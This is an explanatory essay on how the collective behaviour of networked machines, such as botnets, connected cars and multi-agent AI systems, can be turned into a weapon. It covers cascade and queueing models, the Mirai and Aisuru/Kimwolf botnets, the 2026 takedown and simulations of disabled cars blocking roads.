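# Can the collective behaviour of networked machines be turned into a weapon, and what does that mean for the safety of multi-agent AI?

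## What a collective property is and when an attack uses one

A networked machine is any device that exchanges data with other devices, such as a home router, a security camera, a server in a data centre or a car with a mobile connection. These machines share cables, roads, power grids and the company servers that send them instructions. When many of them do the same thing at the same moment, they can have an effect that none of them could have alone.

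Attackers already exploit collective properties. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines overload a service so that legitimate users cannot reach it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, classes an attack as DDoS when multiple machines operate together against one target. Often the machines form a botnet, a set of compromised devices controlled from a common source without their owners' consent.

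Networked machines now include AI agents as well as cameras and cars. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, observes the result and continues. Several agents that interact or share an environment make up a multi-agent system. They may belong to one company that has split a job between them, or to strangers whose agents meet in a marketplace. Checking each agent separately is not enough to show that the group is safe. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), a large, distributed system can still run into deadlock (every agent waits for another) or livelock (all stay busy but none makes progress), even if each agent is safe when considered individually.

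### Collective properties and emergence

A collective property is a feature of a group of machines that no single member has. The total load on a server is an example. Traffic flow is another, because a single car has a speed but it takes many cars to make a flow or a jam.

Emergence is a narrower and more disputed idea. Here it means group behaviour that results from the members' interactions but cannot be identified by examining any one member. The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and chooses novelty, meaning that the whole has a property that its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny even though a single gold atom is not. He excludes volume, mass and charge because the value for the whole is just the sum of the values for the parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this exclusion to G. H. Lewes, who in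 1875 distinguished emergent effects from "resultant" ones, which one can calculate by adding or subtracting causes. Other writers focus on surprise. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) describes a view on which predicting emergence is a contradiction in terms, and the only way to learn what a swarm will do is to run it.

Surprise is a poor criterion for emergence in security work because it depends on who is watching. The philosopher Wimsatt observes in *Aggregativity* that most scientists treat a property as emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. This is easier to check, because one can test whether the property behaves like a sum. A sum stays the same when parts are swapped, regrouped, or taken apart and put back together, and it grows in proportion as parts are added. The weight of a thousand routers meets these conditions, but the route that data takes through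 them does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* reserves the label "strong" for emergence that conflicts with the view that physical facts fix everything else, and computer networks give no reason to think they have emergence of that kind.

Total load is therefore a collective property but not an emergent one. To flood a website, an attacker only needs the loads from individual machines to add up to more than the server can handle.

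### Four ways a group effect arises

The simplest kind of group effect is aggregation, in which the total is the sum of the members' separate contributions. Twice as many devices, each sending the same amount of data, produce twice the traffic, whichever devices they are. Knowing the number of devices and how much each can send is enough to calculate the total.

A sum can reach a threshold, a level at which a small further change alters the behaviour of the whole system. If a server can answer 10,000 requests a second, every visitor gets a page at 9,900, but at 10,100 a queue forms and keeps growing. McKenzie notes that social scientists call this a tipping point, but he warns against inferring emergence from every jump. The density of water drops abruptly when it boils, yet liquid and vapour differ only in degree, and a physicist can turn one into the other without any jump. Some thresholds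 depend on position as well as quantity. In percolation, scattered blockages join into a barrier across a whole system, or scattered links join into a path across it. Traffic models from 2017 and 2019 applied this idea to roads full of disabled cars.

In a cascade, one member's failure or reaction triggers the next. The classic treatment is Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which a threshold belongs to a person instead of a system and is the number of others who must act before that person does. Macy and Evtushenko retell his best-known example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020). A crowd of 100 people contains one who will riot unprompted, one who will join after seeing one rioter, one who needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts and everyone follows. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone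 who needs to see two, the average threshold barely changes, but the cascade stops at a single rioter.

Macy and Evtushenko then gave each member a small chance of acting out of turn. Surprisingly, this removed most of the unpredictability, because now and then somebody acts early and bridges the gap where the chain would have broken. Devices that run the same software to the same fixed rule have little of this randomness, so they may behave more like Granovetter's brittle original model than human crowds do. If every vehicle in a fleet stops when one neighbour stops, and none stops unprompted, the fleet will run normally until something stops one vehicle, and the stop can then spread to the rest.

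Granovetter's rioters can all see one another, whereas machines usually respond to a few neighbours. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out what difference that makes. Each node in his model has *k* neighbours and switches on once a certain fraction of them, φ, has switched on. If only one neighbour is on, the node responds only when φ is no larger than 1/*k*. Watts calls such nodes vulnerable, and he conjectured that a tiny shock can sweep the network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster running right through it, which turns a question about cascades into one about percolation. The boundary lies where

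Σ *k*(*k* − 1) ρₖ pₖ = *z*

Here pₖ is the share of nodes with *k* neighbours, ρₖ is the probability that such a node is vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of neighbours. When the left side is smaller than *z*, vulnerable nodes form small, isolated clusters and shocks die out. When it is larger, some shocks spread through the whole network. Simulations of 10,000 nodes, each starting with one node switched on, closely matched the predicted boundary.

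Extra links give a shock more routes, but they also lower ρₖ by making each neighbour a smaller fraction of what a node responds to. Cascades therefore occur only in a range between too few links and too many. Near the top of that range they are rarest and hardest to anticipate, because nearly every shock dies out but an occasional one spreads to most of the network. Variety among the nodes can help or hurt. In the model, more varied trigger points made large cascades more likely, while more variation in the number of neighbours made them less likely. Watts acknowledges that his random networks are a first approximation, and his nodes never switch off once they are on. His real-world example of a "robust yet fragile" system is the western US power grid, which failed in a cascade on 10 August 1996 after withstanding many comparable disturbances.

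The remaining route to a group effect is joint ability through division of labour: members with different skills, information or access complete a task that none of them could complete alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a way to measure it. Take two agents, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y. The information that the pair carries about the outcome splits into four parts:

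I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Information about an outcome is redundant if either agent alone can provide it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Suppose two agents each independently hold a random 0 or 1, and the outcome is whether the digits match. Knowing one digit leaves the chance of a match at 50%, but knowing both determines the outcome, so all the information is synergistic. If one agent is a copy of the other, the synergy disappears. Riedl and Rosas draw the general rule that clones acting in lockstep can supply only redundant information. By their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome that matters.

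The measure is hard to apply. Mutual information supplies only three equations for the four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy, and the candidates rest on partly incompatible requirements. The full calculation also becomes intractable at around six members, so anyone studying a large fleet would have to use pairs, small subsets or summary scores. Riedl has applied such scores to groups of ten language-model agents. The agents proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Neither redundancy nor synergy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when their members worked towards the same goal and also took on different roles.

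A million copies of one program give an attacker volume and staying power, since removing a thousand of them barely weakens the attack, but no skill that a single copy lacks. A team with distinct roles may have a new ability, but that ability is fragile because, as Riedl and Rosas point out, the failure of even one element can disrupt synergy.

### A test for collective attacks

Many attacks involve multiple machines without using a collective property. A usable test is that **an attack uses a collective property if the harm depends on machines acting or failing together, so that the same acts, spread over time or done in isolation, would not cause it.** The test needs both alternatives because an overload depends on timing, whereas in a division of labour the parts may be done days apart and the harm comes from somebody combining them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan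 and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule to exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. If one steals the passwords stored on a million separate computers, each owner loses their own passwords and would have lost just as much had the worm reached nobody else. The total loss would be roughly the same if the thefts were spread over ten years. The attack therefore fails the test, even though the damage is large. The worm does spread in a cascade, but the cascade is only the thief's means of delivery, and breaking into the computers one at a time would have done the same harm. If the thief later orders all the infected machines to flood a hospital's website, that second attack passes the test.

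The overloaded website is the clear positive case. Go back to the server that can answer 10,000 requests a second. If 100,000 machines each send one request within the same second, demand is ten times what the server can handle. Spread those requests evenly over an hour and they come to about 28 a second, which nobody would notice. No single request does any damage, so there is no harm left to find once the requests are apart. (A weak server that one powerful machine can exhaust alone is a different matter. The service still goes down, but the attack has not relied on a group.)

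The same overload can happen without an attacker. *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) compares malicious floods with flash events, in which legitimate requests degrade a site or take it down. Its examples are the rush for news on 11 September, the release of Ken Starr's report and a Victoria's Secret webcast. The effect is collective, but it isn't an attack, because nobody set out to deny anyone the service. The word "attack" in the test therefore requires intent, which traffic figures alone may not establish.

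The test is harder to apply to a fleet of vehicles that all depend on one central server. If someone disables the server, every vehicle stops. The attack hits one machine and the vehicles do not interact, so there is no emergence or cascade among them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many machines fail simultaneously because they share a design, a supplier or a service. One such incident can cause both individual and collective harms, so the test has to be applied to each harm separately. A passenger who misses an appointment would have missed it if only that car had stopped, so this harm fails the test, and the total is just a sum of individual losses, as with stolen passwords. A road that ambulances cannot get through passes the test, even though the attack had a single target, because the same breakdowns spread over a year would have required only an occasional tow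 truck.

### How an attacker reaches the group

The most direct way to turn the collective behaviour of networked machines into a weapon is to take over the machines, as the controller of a botnet does. The machines then do things their owners never asked for, and an owner who inspects one closely enough may find the intrusion.

An attacker can also mislead machines through their normal inputs, without compromising them. A navigation system that receives a false report of a closed road, or a dispatch service that receives bookings from people who don't intend to travel, still works as its designers intended. The members can also be people. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration by Raman and colleagues that coordinated misinformation about energy use could destabilise a power grid and even black it out. A search for compromised devices would find nothing in such a case, because the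 fault shows only in the pattern of inputs across the group.

An attacker can also disturb a few members and rely on the rest to react. If the attacker stops one vehicle, for example, the ones behind it brake, and most of the affected machines never have contact with the attacker. This method needs the least access but gives the least control. In Watts's model, most shocks fade away, and those that set off a global cascade may look no different beforehand, so an attacker who needs a particular result at a particular time cannot count on this method.

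An intruder can use a central server to attack a fleet in all three ways. Sending commands through the server takes over the fleet, feeding it false data misleads the fleet, and switching it off disturbs a single component and leaves every vehicle to respond.

These distinctions also complicate the usual line between safety and security. Hammond and colleagues describe safety work as preventing harm from a system and security work as preventing harm to it. When an attacker hijacks a fleet, harm to the vehicles causes the harm from them. Attacks differ from accidents in intent, but the mechanism can be identical, as the flash crowds show. Accidents are therefore evidence about attacks, within limits. A software fault that halts a thousand cars proves that the cars can all fail together, but not that an outsider could get the access needed to halt them on purpose. A clean record is weaker evidence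 of safety from attack than from accident, because random faults seldom produce a rare and damaging combination of conditions, while an attacker can look for one.

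## Botnets that overwhelm a service by acting together

DDoS attacks are the best-documented case of networked machines turned into a weapon, with evidence from police seizures, criminal charges and a decade of measurements. This evidence is good enough to check the common claims that such an attack is "mere addition" and that the police can stop it by removing the people in control.

### What gives way in an overload

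A request to a website passes through several pieces of equipment, each with its own limit. The cable into the building carries only so many bits per second. Routers and firewalls can process only so many packets (small units of data) per second, however small each one is. The server behind them can answer only so many requests per second. Attackers can cut visitors off by exhausting any one of these limits, because visitors' traffic has to get through all the equipment.

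An attack often disables other equipment before it fills the cable. Pogorelec (2026), in *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity*, reports measurements by NetScout, a company that sells network monitoring and DDoS protection. Firewalls, and the load balancers that share work among servers, can run out of resources while the cable still has room. Floods of billions of packets per second have also overwhelmed line cards, the components that forward traffic inside a large router. A failed line card can disconnect customers and whole networks that were not under attack.

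In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic on its way to other people's websites, gives rough figures for how much traffic an attack needs. An attack of 100 megabits (million bits) per second can overwhelm a server or website. At 100 gigabits per second, a thousand times more, most unprotected data centres go offline, and attacks above one terabit (a trillion bits) per second, or 1 Tbps, strain even major internet infrastructure. One machine on a good connection can send 100 megabits per second, but no ordinary device can reach the higher levels alone, so the attacker needs many machines.

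Attackers can send traffic straight from compromised devices, or they can get other people's servers to send replies to the victim. Engineers call the second method reflection, or amplification when the replies are larger than the requests. Attackers mislead the reflecting servers through their normal inputs, using requests that look ordinary, and don't need to break into them. Direct traffic is more common and made up 64.4% of the attacks NetScout observed in the first half of 2026.

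### A queue near its limit

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why devices that are harmless one by one can do damage together. In the simplest textbook model, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ. One server handles them in turn at an average rate μ, and nobody gives up waiting. The time each request takes also varies at random. If ρ = λ/μ is the share of the time that the server is busy, then the chance of finding exactly *n* requests in the system is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number present is ρ/(1 − ρ). A general result called Little's law says that this average equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time *T* that a request spends in the system. Dividing one by the other gives

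*T* = 1/(μ − λ)

The response time therefore depends on the spare capacity, the gap between what the server can do and what arrives. For a server that handles 1,000 requests a second, the formula gives these values:

| Requests per second | Server busy | Average number of requests present | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 1 | 2 ms |
| 900 | 90% | 9 | 10 ms |
| 990 | 99% | 99 | 100 ms |
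| 1,000 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 500 requests a second to 900 delays each visitor by 8 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. Adding another 90 requests a second delays them by a further 90 milliseconds. These delays come from randomness in when requests arrive and how long they take. If requests came at perfectly even intervals and each took exactly one millisecond, nobody would wait until demand passed 1,000 requests a second. Real requests come in clumps, and a server can't use earlier idle time to handle them. At 50% load it soon clears a clump, but at 99% the next one usually arrives before the server has finished the last.

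Now suppose that the server receives 500 ordinary requests a second and an attacker adds hijacked cameras that each send 10 more. The first camera raises the mean response time from 2 ms to 2.04 ms. The forty-ninth raises it from 50 ms to 100 ms, and with the fiftieth, the queue grows without limit. Each camera sends the same traffic, but the harm it adds depends on how many others are already active, so an engineer who tested a single camera against the server would find nothing wrong.

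"Mere addition" therefore describes the traffic but not the damage. The load passes Wimsatt's test for a sum, but the delay fails it, because the forty-ninth camera adds far more delay than the first. The delay is still aggregation that crosses a threshold, since it can be calculated from the total arrival rate and the server's capacity without knowing how the cameras are organised. One could argue that it is emergent because requests hold each other up in the queue, but that non-linear effect occurs in the server. The botnet's members need only a common target and a common time, without any clever interaction among them.

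By the same arithmetic, a botnet that far exceeds its target's capacity can lose most of its devices and still overwhelm it. With exactly fifty cameras, unplugging one brings the server back under its limit. With 500 cameras, demand is 5,500 requests a second, and defenders would have to remove more than 450 of them before the queue stopped growing. Until then, most visitors would notice little improvement.

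Once traffic exceeds a server's capacity, the damage also outlasts the attack. If a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second normally receives 900, and an attack adds 1,000 more for 35 seconds, the backlog grows by 900 a second and reaches 31,500. When the attack stops, the server has only 100 requests a second of spare capacity, so it needs another 315 seconds to catch up, nine times as long as the attack. Visitors who press reload and software that automatically resends unanswered requests make this worse, because each retry adds to the demand that caused the delay. The delays can therefore keep generating extra requests after the attack ends. Cloudflare reports that after-effects such as unstable routes and application timeouts can take hours or days to resolve fully.

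Unlike the model, real systems have many servers, which pushes the steep part of the curve closer to full capacity without removing it. They also cap the queue and discard what doesn't fit, so an overloaded site tends to return errors instead of making people wait indefinitely. If demand is ten times capacity and the system discards requests blindly, about nine in ten visitors fail to get through. Limiting how many requests each sender may make can help, but it works poorly when each sender makes only a few.

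### From Mirai to Kimwolf

Botnets of desktop computers existed long before 2016, but attacks that year showed how powerful a botnet of household devices could be. Three young Americans created Mirai, malicious software that took over poorly secured cameras, video recorders and home routers, and at its height it controlled roughly 600,000 of them. The three had started out hosting servers for the game Minecraft, a small, quarrelsome business in which knocking a rival offline could win customers. In September 2016 Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with about 620 gigabits of traffic per second, a record or close to it at the time, and the company that had been protecting the site for free stopped doing so. OVH, a French hosting company, reported an even larger attack the same month.

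One of the creators then published the code, and other people used it to build their own botnets. On 21 October 2016, one of these overwhelmed Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that browsers use to turn a site's name into a numerical address. Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other sites became hard to reach for hours. Their own servers were working, but browsers couldn't find them. This was a common-cause failure, because otherwise unrelated sites all depended on Dyn. The three creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but the code remained available. In the third quarter of 2026, ten years after the first attacks, Cloudflare (2026) classed 46.5% of the attack data it blocked at the network layer as Mirai traffic.

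Krebs's site was a target again in May 2025, when a flood peaked at more than 6.3 Tbps, about ten times the size of the 2016 attack. It was brief and seems to have been a test run for a new botnet. Aisuru was growing quickly by then, having appeared in late 2024, and was breaking records by the middle of 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). In October 2025 its operators used it to start a variant called Kimwolf, which could reach devices on home networks that their owners assumed were hidden behind the router. Many of these devices were cheap, unofficial Android TV boxes. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by January 2026 Kimwolf had spread to more than two million devices, including some in company and government networks.

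Nobody knows exactly how many devices belong to the Aisuru botnet. Cloudflare estimated its size at one to four million devices in the third quarter of 2025. Arelion, which runs one of the large networks that carry traffic between other networks, linked it to more than 500,000, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The figures may differ partly because infected devices drop off and return, and partly because each company can see different parts of the botnet.

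The number of devices in a botnet is a poor guide to the force of its attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* describes a report in which the largest tracked botnet grew to 13.5 million devices in early 2026, yet the 2Tbps attack in the headline is a fraction of the size of Aisuru's. Force depends on how many devices are online at the same moment and how fast their connections can send data. This favoured Aisuru, because most of its firepower in October 2025 came from devices on large American home internet providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, according to KrebsOnSecurity. That made it harder for those companies to limit the collateral damage, because outgoing attack traffic can slow the network that carries it.

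The largest attack with a published size, date and duration came in November 2025. It peaked at 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cloudflare attributed it to Aisuru and Kimwolf. If between one and four million devices took part, each had to send only 8 to 31 megabits per second on average, about the rate a household uses to stream a film. The peak traffic was 314,000 times the level that Cloudflare says is enough to overwhelm a server.

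Cloudflare's systems nevertheless absorbed the flood automatically. The company puts its total network capacity at 500 Tbps, about sixteen times the peak, though that capacity is spread over more than 330 cities and isn't all available in one place. The same flood was many times larger than needed to take most data centres offline, so the amount of traffic a botnet needs depends heavily on its target.

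"Largest on record" also needs a qualification, because companies choose what to publish. Nokia's *First, they found one DDoS cyberweapon. And then, four more* mentions attacks of 33 Tbps or higher, and a slide in *Botnets, Proxies, and the New Era of Hyper-Scale Attacks* by Labovitz (2025), head of technology at Nokia's network-analysis business Deepfield, refers to peaks above 45 Tbps. Arelion's largest figure was only 6.1 Tbps, as one would expect if the traffic of a widely distributed attack reaches its target over many networks.

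Floods were only part of the operators' business. In October 2025 Aisuru's operators began to rent out hundreds of thousands of devices as proxies, which relay a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary home. Experts told KrebsOnSecurity that a glut of such proxies was feeding large-scale data collection for AI projects. A proxy works just as well if the other devices are switched off, so this use mostly fails the test for a collective attack, although the machines are the same. (A customer who needs thousands of different addresses is a borderline case.)

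A stranger episode from the same weeks does pass this test. Domains linked to Aisuru repeatedly rose above Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft in Cloudflare's public ranking of the most requested sites, because the ranking counts requests and the botnet made a great many. Cloudflare's chief executive said that the operators were deliberately inflating their position while also attacking the company's DNS service, and Cloudflare removed the domains from the list. The botnet distorted a public statistic meant to reflect what millions of people do, without needing to make any machine fail.

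### The March 2026 action

On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says that together they had hijacked more than three million devices, most of them everyday objects with a network connection (the "Internet of Things", or IoT). According to court documents, Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, Kimwolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000. The operators sold access to other criminals, and some attackers demanded money from their victims. Some victims reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars, and the department later put the figure above a million dollars for some victims of Kimwolf.

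American investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers that the operators used to send commands, while the Canadian and German police pursued the operators themselves. Seizing the command systems was sensible because the devices in a DDoS botnet work independently of one another and rely on a signal to give them all the same target at the same time. Without that signal, the three million devices no longer attack together. But they stay in place and remain vulnerable, and KrebsOnSecurity had already described several newer botnets that copied Kimwolf's methods and competed for the same pool of machines. Making such devices harder to hijack is largely a matter for manufacturers and device-security law.

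Other police operations followed, which complicates any before-and-after comparison. In April, 21 countries ran an operation called PowerOFF that targeted more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services, websites that sell attacks by subscription, and took down 53 domains. In May, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in both countries.

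### Did the takedown work?

Network-layer attacks target the equipment that carries packets rather than the web server's software. Cloudflare's figures for 2026 show that these attacks kept increasing, but those above 1 Tbps rose and then fell.

| 2026 | Network-layer attacks | Attacks above 1 Tbps | Above 1 Tbps, per million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10.0 million | 130 | 13 |
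| April–June | 13.2 million | 805 | 61 |
| July–September | 18.2 million | 251 | 14 |

Cloudflare says that the drop in attacks above 1 Tbps, from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third, is "possibly" a result of the action against the four botnets. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) changed this to "likely". The timing doesn't fit either claim well. Cloudflare counted 935 of these attacks in the first half of the year, which leaves 130 for the first quarter. The seizures took place twelve days before that quarter ended. If they had quickly reduced the number of attacks, the second quarter should have had few, but it had six times as many as the first. Even after the drop, the third quarter had nearly twice as many as the first.

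The effect may have been delayed. Rival groups may have picked up the abandoned devices in the spring and lost them again, or the May arrest may have frightened other operators. Cloudflare doesn't break the 805 attacks down by month, so they may have been concentrated in April, its peak month for attack traffic. Cloudflare suggests PowerOFF as a possible reason for the decline afterwards. A fall that began in late April or May would fit the later police operations better than the March one.

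Another possible explanation for the decline doesn't involve the police. One form of reflection, which abuses a directory service called CLDAP on other people's servers, grew by 580% between the first and second quarters and then dropped by 99.5% in the third. The giant attacks rose and fell over the same months. If many of them relied on CLDAP, they may have declined because attackers abandoned that method or because the owners of the exposed servers closed them off. Cloudflare doesn't say which methods the largest attacks used, so the match could be a coincidence. NetScout attributes much of the growth in very large attacks in the first half of 2026 to operators associated with Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and their successors, which is evidence against the CLDAP explanation.

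The numbers could still go up after a successful takedown if, as the word "successors" suggests, new botnets replaced the old ones. Nokia's *One year later* (2026), adapted from a talk in June, says that the company helped to take down Kimwolf's control servers and that Kimwolf is no longer active. The article's title adds that the wider problem of botnets built from home proxies "got bigger, not smaller". Cloudflare also reports new variants, including Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. On this evidence, the March action achieved its aim against at least one of its four targets, and botnets run by other groups took over within weeks.

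A count of attacks above a cut-off can also mislead by itself. Three million devices that each send 10 megabits per second can produce 30 Tbps under one controller. If forty competing groups split them equally, each group can produce only 0.75 Tbps, so the number of attacks above 1 Tbps falls to zero although the devices and their combined capacity haven't changed. Something like this may have happened in the summer, but it can't fully explain the drop in large attacks, because total attack traffic fell as well. Cloudflare blocked 165 petabytes of attack data in April. From July to September it blocked an average of about 91 petabytes a month at the network layer, or about 123 with attacks on web servers included.

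The first quarter of 2026 also looks odd against the longer run of data. Cloudflare saw an average of 14 "hyper-volumetric" attacks a day in the third quarter of 2025, and *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a further rise of 40% in the fourth. The 130 attacks of early 2026 come to fewer than two a day. The two series aren't comparable, because "hyper-volumetric" also covers attacks with extreme numbers of packets or requests. Still, the gap is wide enough that giant attacks may already have been declining before any servers were seized. One possible cause is that on 2 January the security firm Synthient publicly disclosed the flaw Kimwolf was using to spread. KrebsOnSecurity says the disclosure slowed the botnet somewhat.

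The claim that the March action caused the fall in the third quarter is therefore weak. The action may have contributed, and without it there might have been far more than 805 giant attacks in the spring, but we can't tell from quarterly totals. Monthly counts of attacks by each botnet would be a much better test.

### Who is counting

Cloudflare sells protection against DDoS attacks, and its reports end by arguing for its own services. A growing threat is good for its business, though that is no reason to think its figures are false. The figures also cover only attacks on its own network, which it says protects more than 20% of the web. Sites that have paid for protection may be more or less attractive to attackers than the average site, and outsiders can't correct for that.

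NetScout recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, while Cloudflare counted 23.2 million at the network layer alone. NetScout also has products to sell, so commercial interest on one side can't explain the gap. The two companies watch different networks and may count attacks differently. If a target receives five bursts in ten minutes, one system may log five attacks and another may log one. Their growth rates also differ. NetScout's total rose by nearly a quarter on the year before, while Cloudflare's third-quarter figure rose by 208%. The German company Link11 found a 42% fall in attacks on European organisations in the first half of the year, according to Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*.

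The three companies agree more closely on the size of the largest attacks. Link11 recorded new highs in bandwidth, packet rate and total data. NetScout found that attacks above 1 Tbps or a billion packets per second had increased by 1,286% in a year. Several independent sources therefore support the finding that giant attacks increased in the first half of 2026, but so far only Cloudflare has reported a fall in the third quarter.

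Giant attacks are a tiny minority. In the third quarter, 98% of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked stayed under one gigabit per second, and 96% lasted less than ten minutes. Cloudflare regards this pattern as typical of DDoS-for-hire services. One gigabit per second is still ten times the traffic that Cloudflare says can overwhelm a server, and 32 to 125 hijacked TV boxes can generate it at 8 to 31 megabits per second each. The police can therefore break up a botnet of three million devices and still leave behind thousands of groups large enough to launch such an attack.

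## A traffic model of many cars disabled at once

The comparison between botnets and cars goes back to four physicists, Skanda Vivek, David Yanni, Peter Yunker and Jesse Silverberg. In *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017), they cite DDoS attacks as an example of how "collective properties have already been weaponized by malicious hackers" and ask what the same could mean for traffic. They simulate what happens to the other traffic when a large number of internet-connected cars stop at the same instant, wherever they are on the road. Their *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019) adds a formula for the chance that a road becomes impassable and applies it to Manhattan.

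Both studies start with the cars already stopped and don't examine how anyone could stop them. *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities*, a 2019 Georgia Tech press release, adds that the researchers are not cybersecurity experts and make no claim about how likely such an attack is. In the supplement to their earlier preprint, they called the hacking of autonomous vehicles practically inevitable because ready-made software had put many kinds of hacking within reach of people with basic skills. But the demonstrations on real cars that they cite, such as one in which two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee, each involved a single vehicle and don't show that anyone could disable thousands at once. The results are best read as conditional, describing what would follow if that many cars stopped.

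### How the simulated cars drive

In the 2017 model each car wants to reach its preferred speed and to avoid the car ahead. Its acceleration is

(*v*₀ − *v*)/τ − ε(1 − *g*/*R*)^(3/2)

The first term represents the driver's urge to speed up. The car's current speed is *v*, the driver's preferred speed is *v*₀, and τ is a response time. A car that starts from rest on an empty road reaches about 63% of *v*₀ after τ seconds. The second term represents the urge to hold back, and it applies only when the distance *g* to the next car is shorter than *R*. The researchers set *R* at 58 metres, the distance a car travels in two seconds at 29 metres per second (65 miles an hour). They chose the strength ε so that a stationary car touching the one in front stays where it is.

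Human drivers in the model have preferred speeds that vary around an average of 29 metres per second, and they take 2 seconds to respond. Autonomous cars all have a preferred speed of exactly 29 metres per second and respond in a tenth of a second. Lane changes follow an existing rule called MOBIL, under which a car moves over if doing so reduces the total braking of itself, the car it leaves behind and the car it cuts in front of. At each step a car has only a 50% chance of considering a change, because otherwise every driver would move into the same gap at once.

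The main simulations use a three-lane road one kilometre long, where a car that leaves at one end reappears at the other. Cars start at random positions. Once the traffic has settled, the researchers set the preferred speed of every autonomous car to zero. These cars become obstacles scattered across the lanes, and the human drivers try to get round them.

Before the stoppage, autonomous cars help. A road full of them carries nearly 20% more traffic at its peak than a road full of human drivers. When half the cars are autonomous and all of those stop, the peak flow drops by nearly 60%, and at densities above about 20 cars per kilometre per lane nothing moves at all. Flow already suffers badly once the disabled share passes 10 to 20%. At that share the benefit to ordinary traffic is still small, so the preprint concludes that the risk arrives earlier than the benefit. (That comparison counts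 only the flow of traffic. Fewer crashes, for example, would be a benefit from the first car.)

### Barriers and clogs

Traffic can stop through clogging or percolation. A clog develops over time. People hurrying through a doorway, or grains running through a funnel, may flow freely for a while and then jam, so whether an observer sees a jam depends on how long they watch. Percolation is immediate and depends only on geometry. Three cars that stop roughly side by side on a three-lane road block it at once, and a single photograph would show the blockage, but if they stop far apart, other cars can weave round them.

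Vivek and colleagues had good reasons to think that their simulated roads closed by percolation. Cars almost always either moved at about the average speed that the total flow predicted or did not move at all. Which of these happened depended mainly on the number of stopped cars per kilometre, and much less on their share of the traffic. The team then scattered obstacles at random on an empty road, without simulating any driving, and counted how often the obstacles formed a barrier. The result closely matched how often traffic had stopped in the full simulation.

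This shortcut needs one adjustment, because moving cars need some clearance and so a stopped car can block more road than its own length. The researchers derived this blocked length from the balance of forces in their model. It averaged 8.5 metres when the moving cars had human drivers and 4.5 metres, a single car length, when they were autonomous. The researchers also tested the older Nagel–Schreckenberg model, in which cars hop between cells on a grid and sometimes slow down at random. Its curve of flow against density looks clearly different, but the chance of a complete stop again followed the geometry.

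Moving one stopped car a short distance can open or close a road, whereas the load from a botnet stays the same if its devices trade places. The barrier the cars form is therefore a collective property that fails Wimsatt's test for being merely the sum of their individual effects. It is more doubtful that the barrier is emergent, despite the preprint's title, because the stopped cars do not interact and only their arrangement matters.

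### From stopped cars to a blocked road

The formula in the 2019 paper estimates the chance of a barrier from the density of stopped cars, without simulating any traffic. A simplified version of the reasoning looks like this:

*P* = 1 − (1 − (ρ*d*)ⁿ)^(*L*/*d*)

*P* is the probability that the road is impassable. ρ is the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, *n* is the number of lanes and *L* is the length of the road. *d* is the length of a stretch so short that one stopped car in each lane leaves no room to weave through.

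In the formula, ρ*d* is roughly the chance that a given lane has a stopped car within a given stretch, if stopped cars are sparse and randomly placed. A stretch closes only when all *n* lanes have a stopped car, which has probability (ρ*d*)ⁿ if the lanes are independent. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the stretch stays open. The road contains *L*/*d* such stretches, and traffic gets through only if all of them are open, so the formula raises the chance that one stretch is open to the power *L*/*d*. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one stretch is closed.

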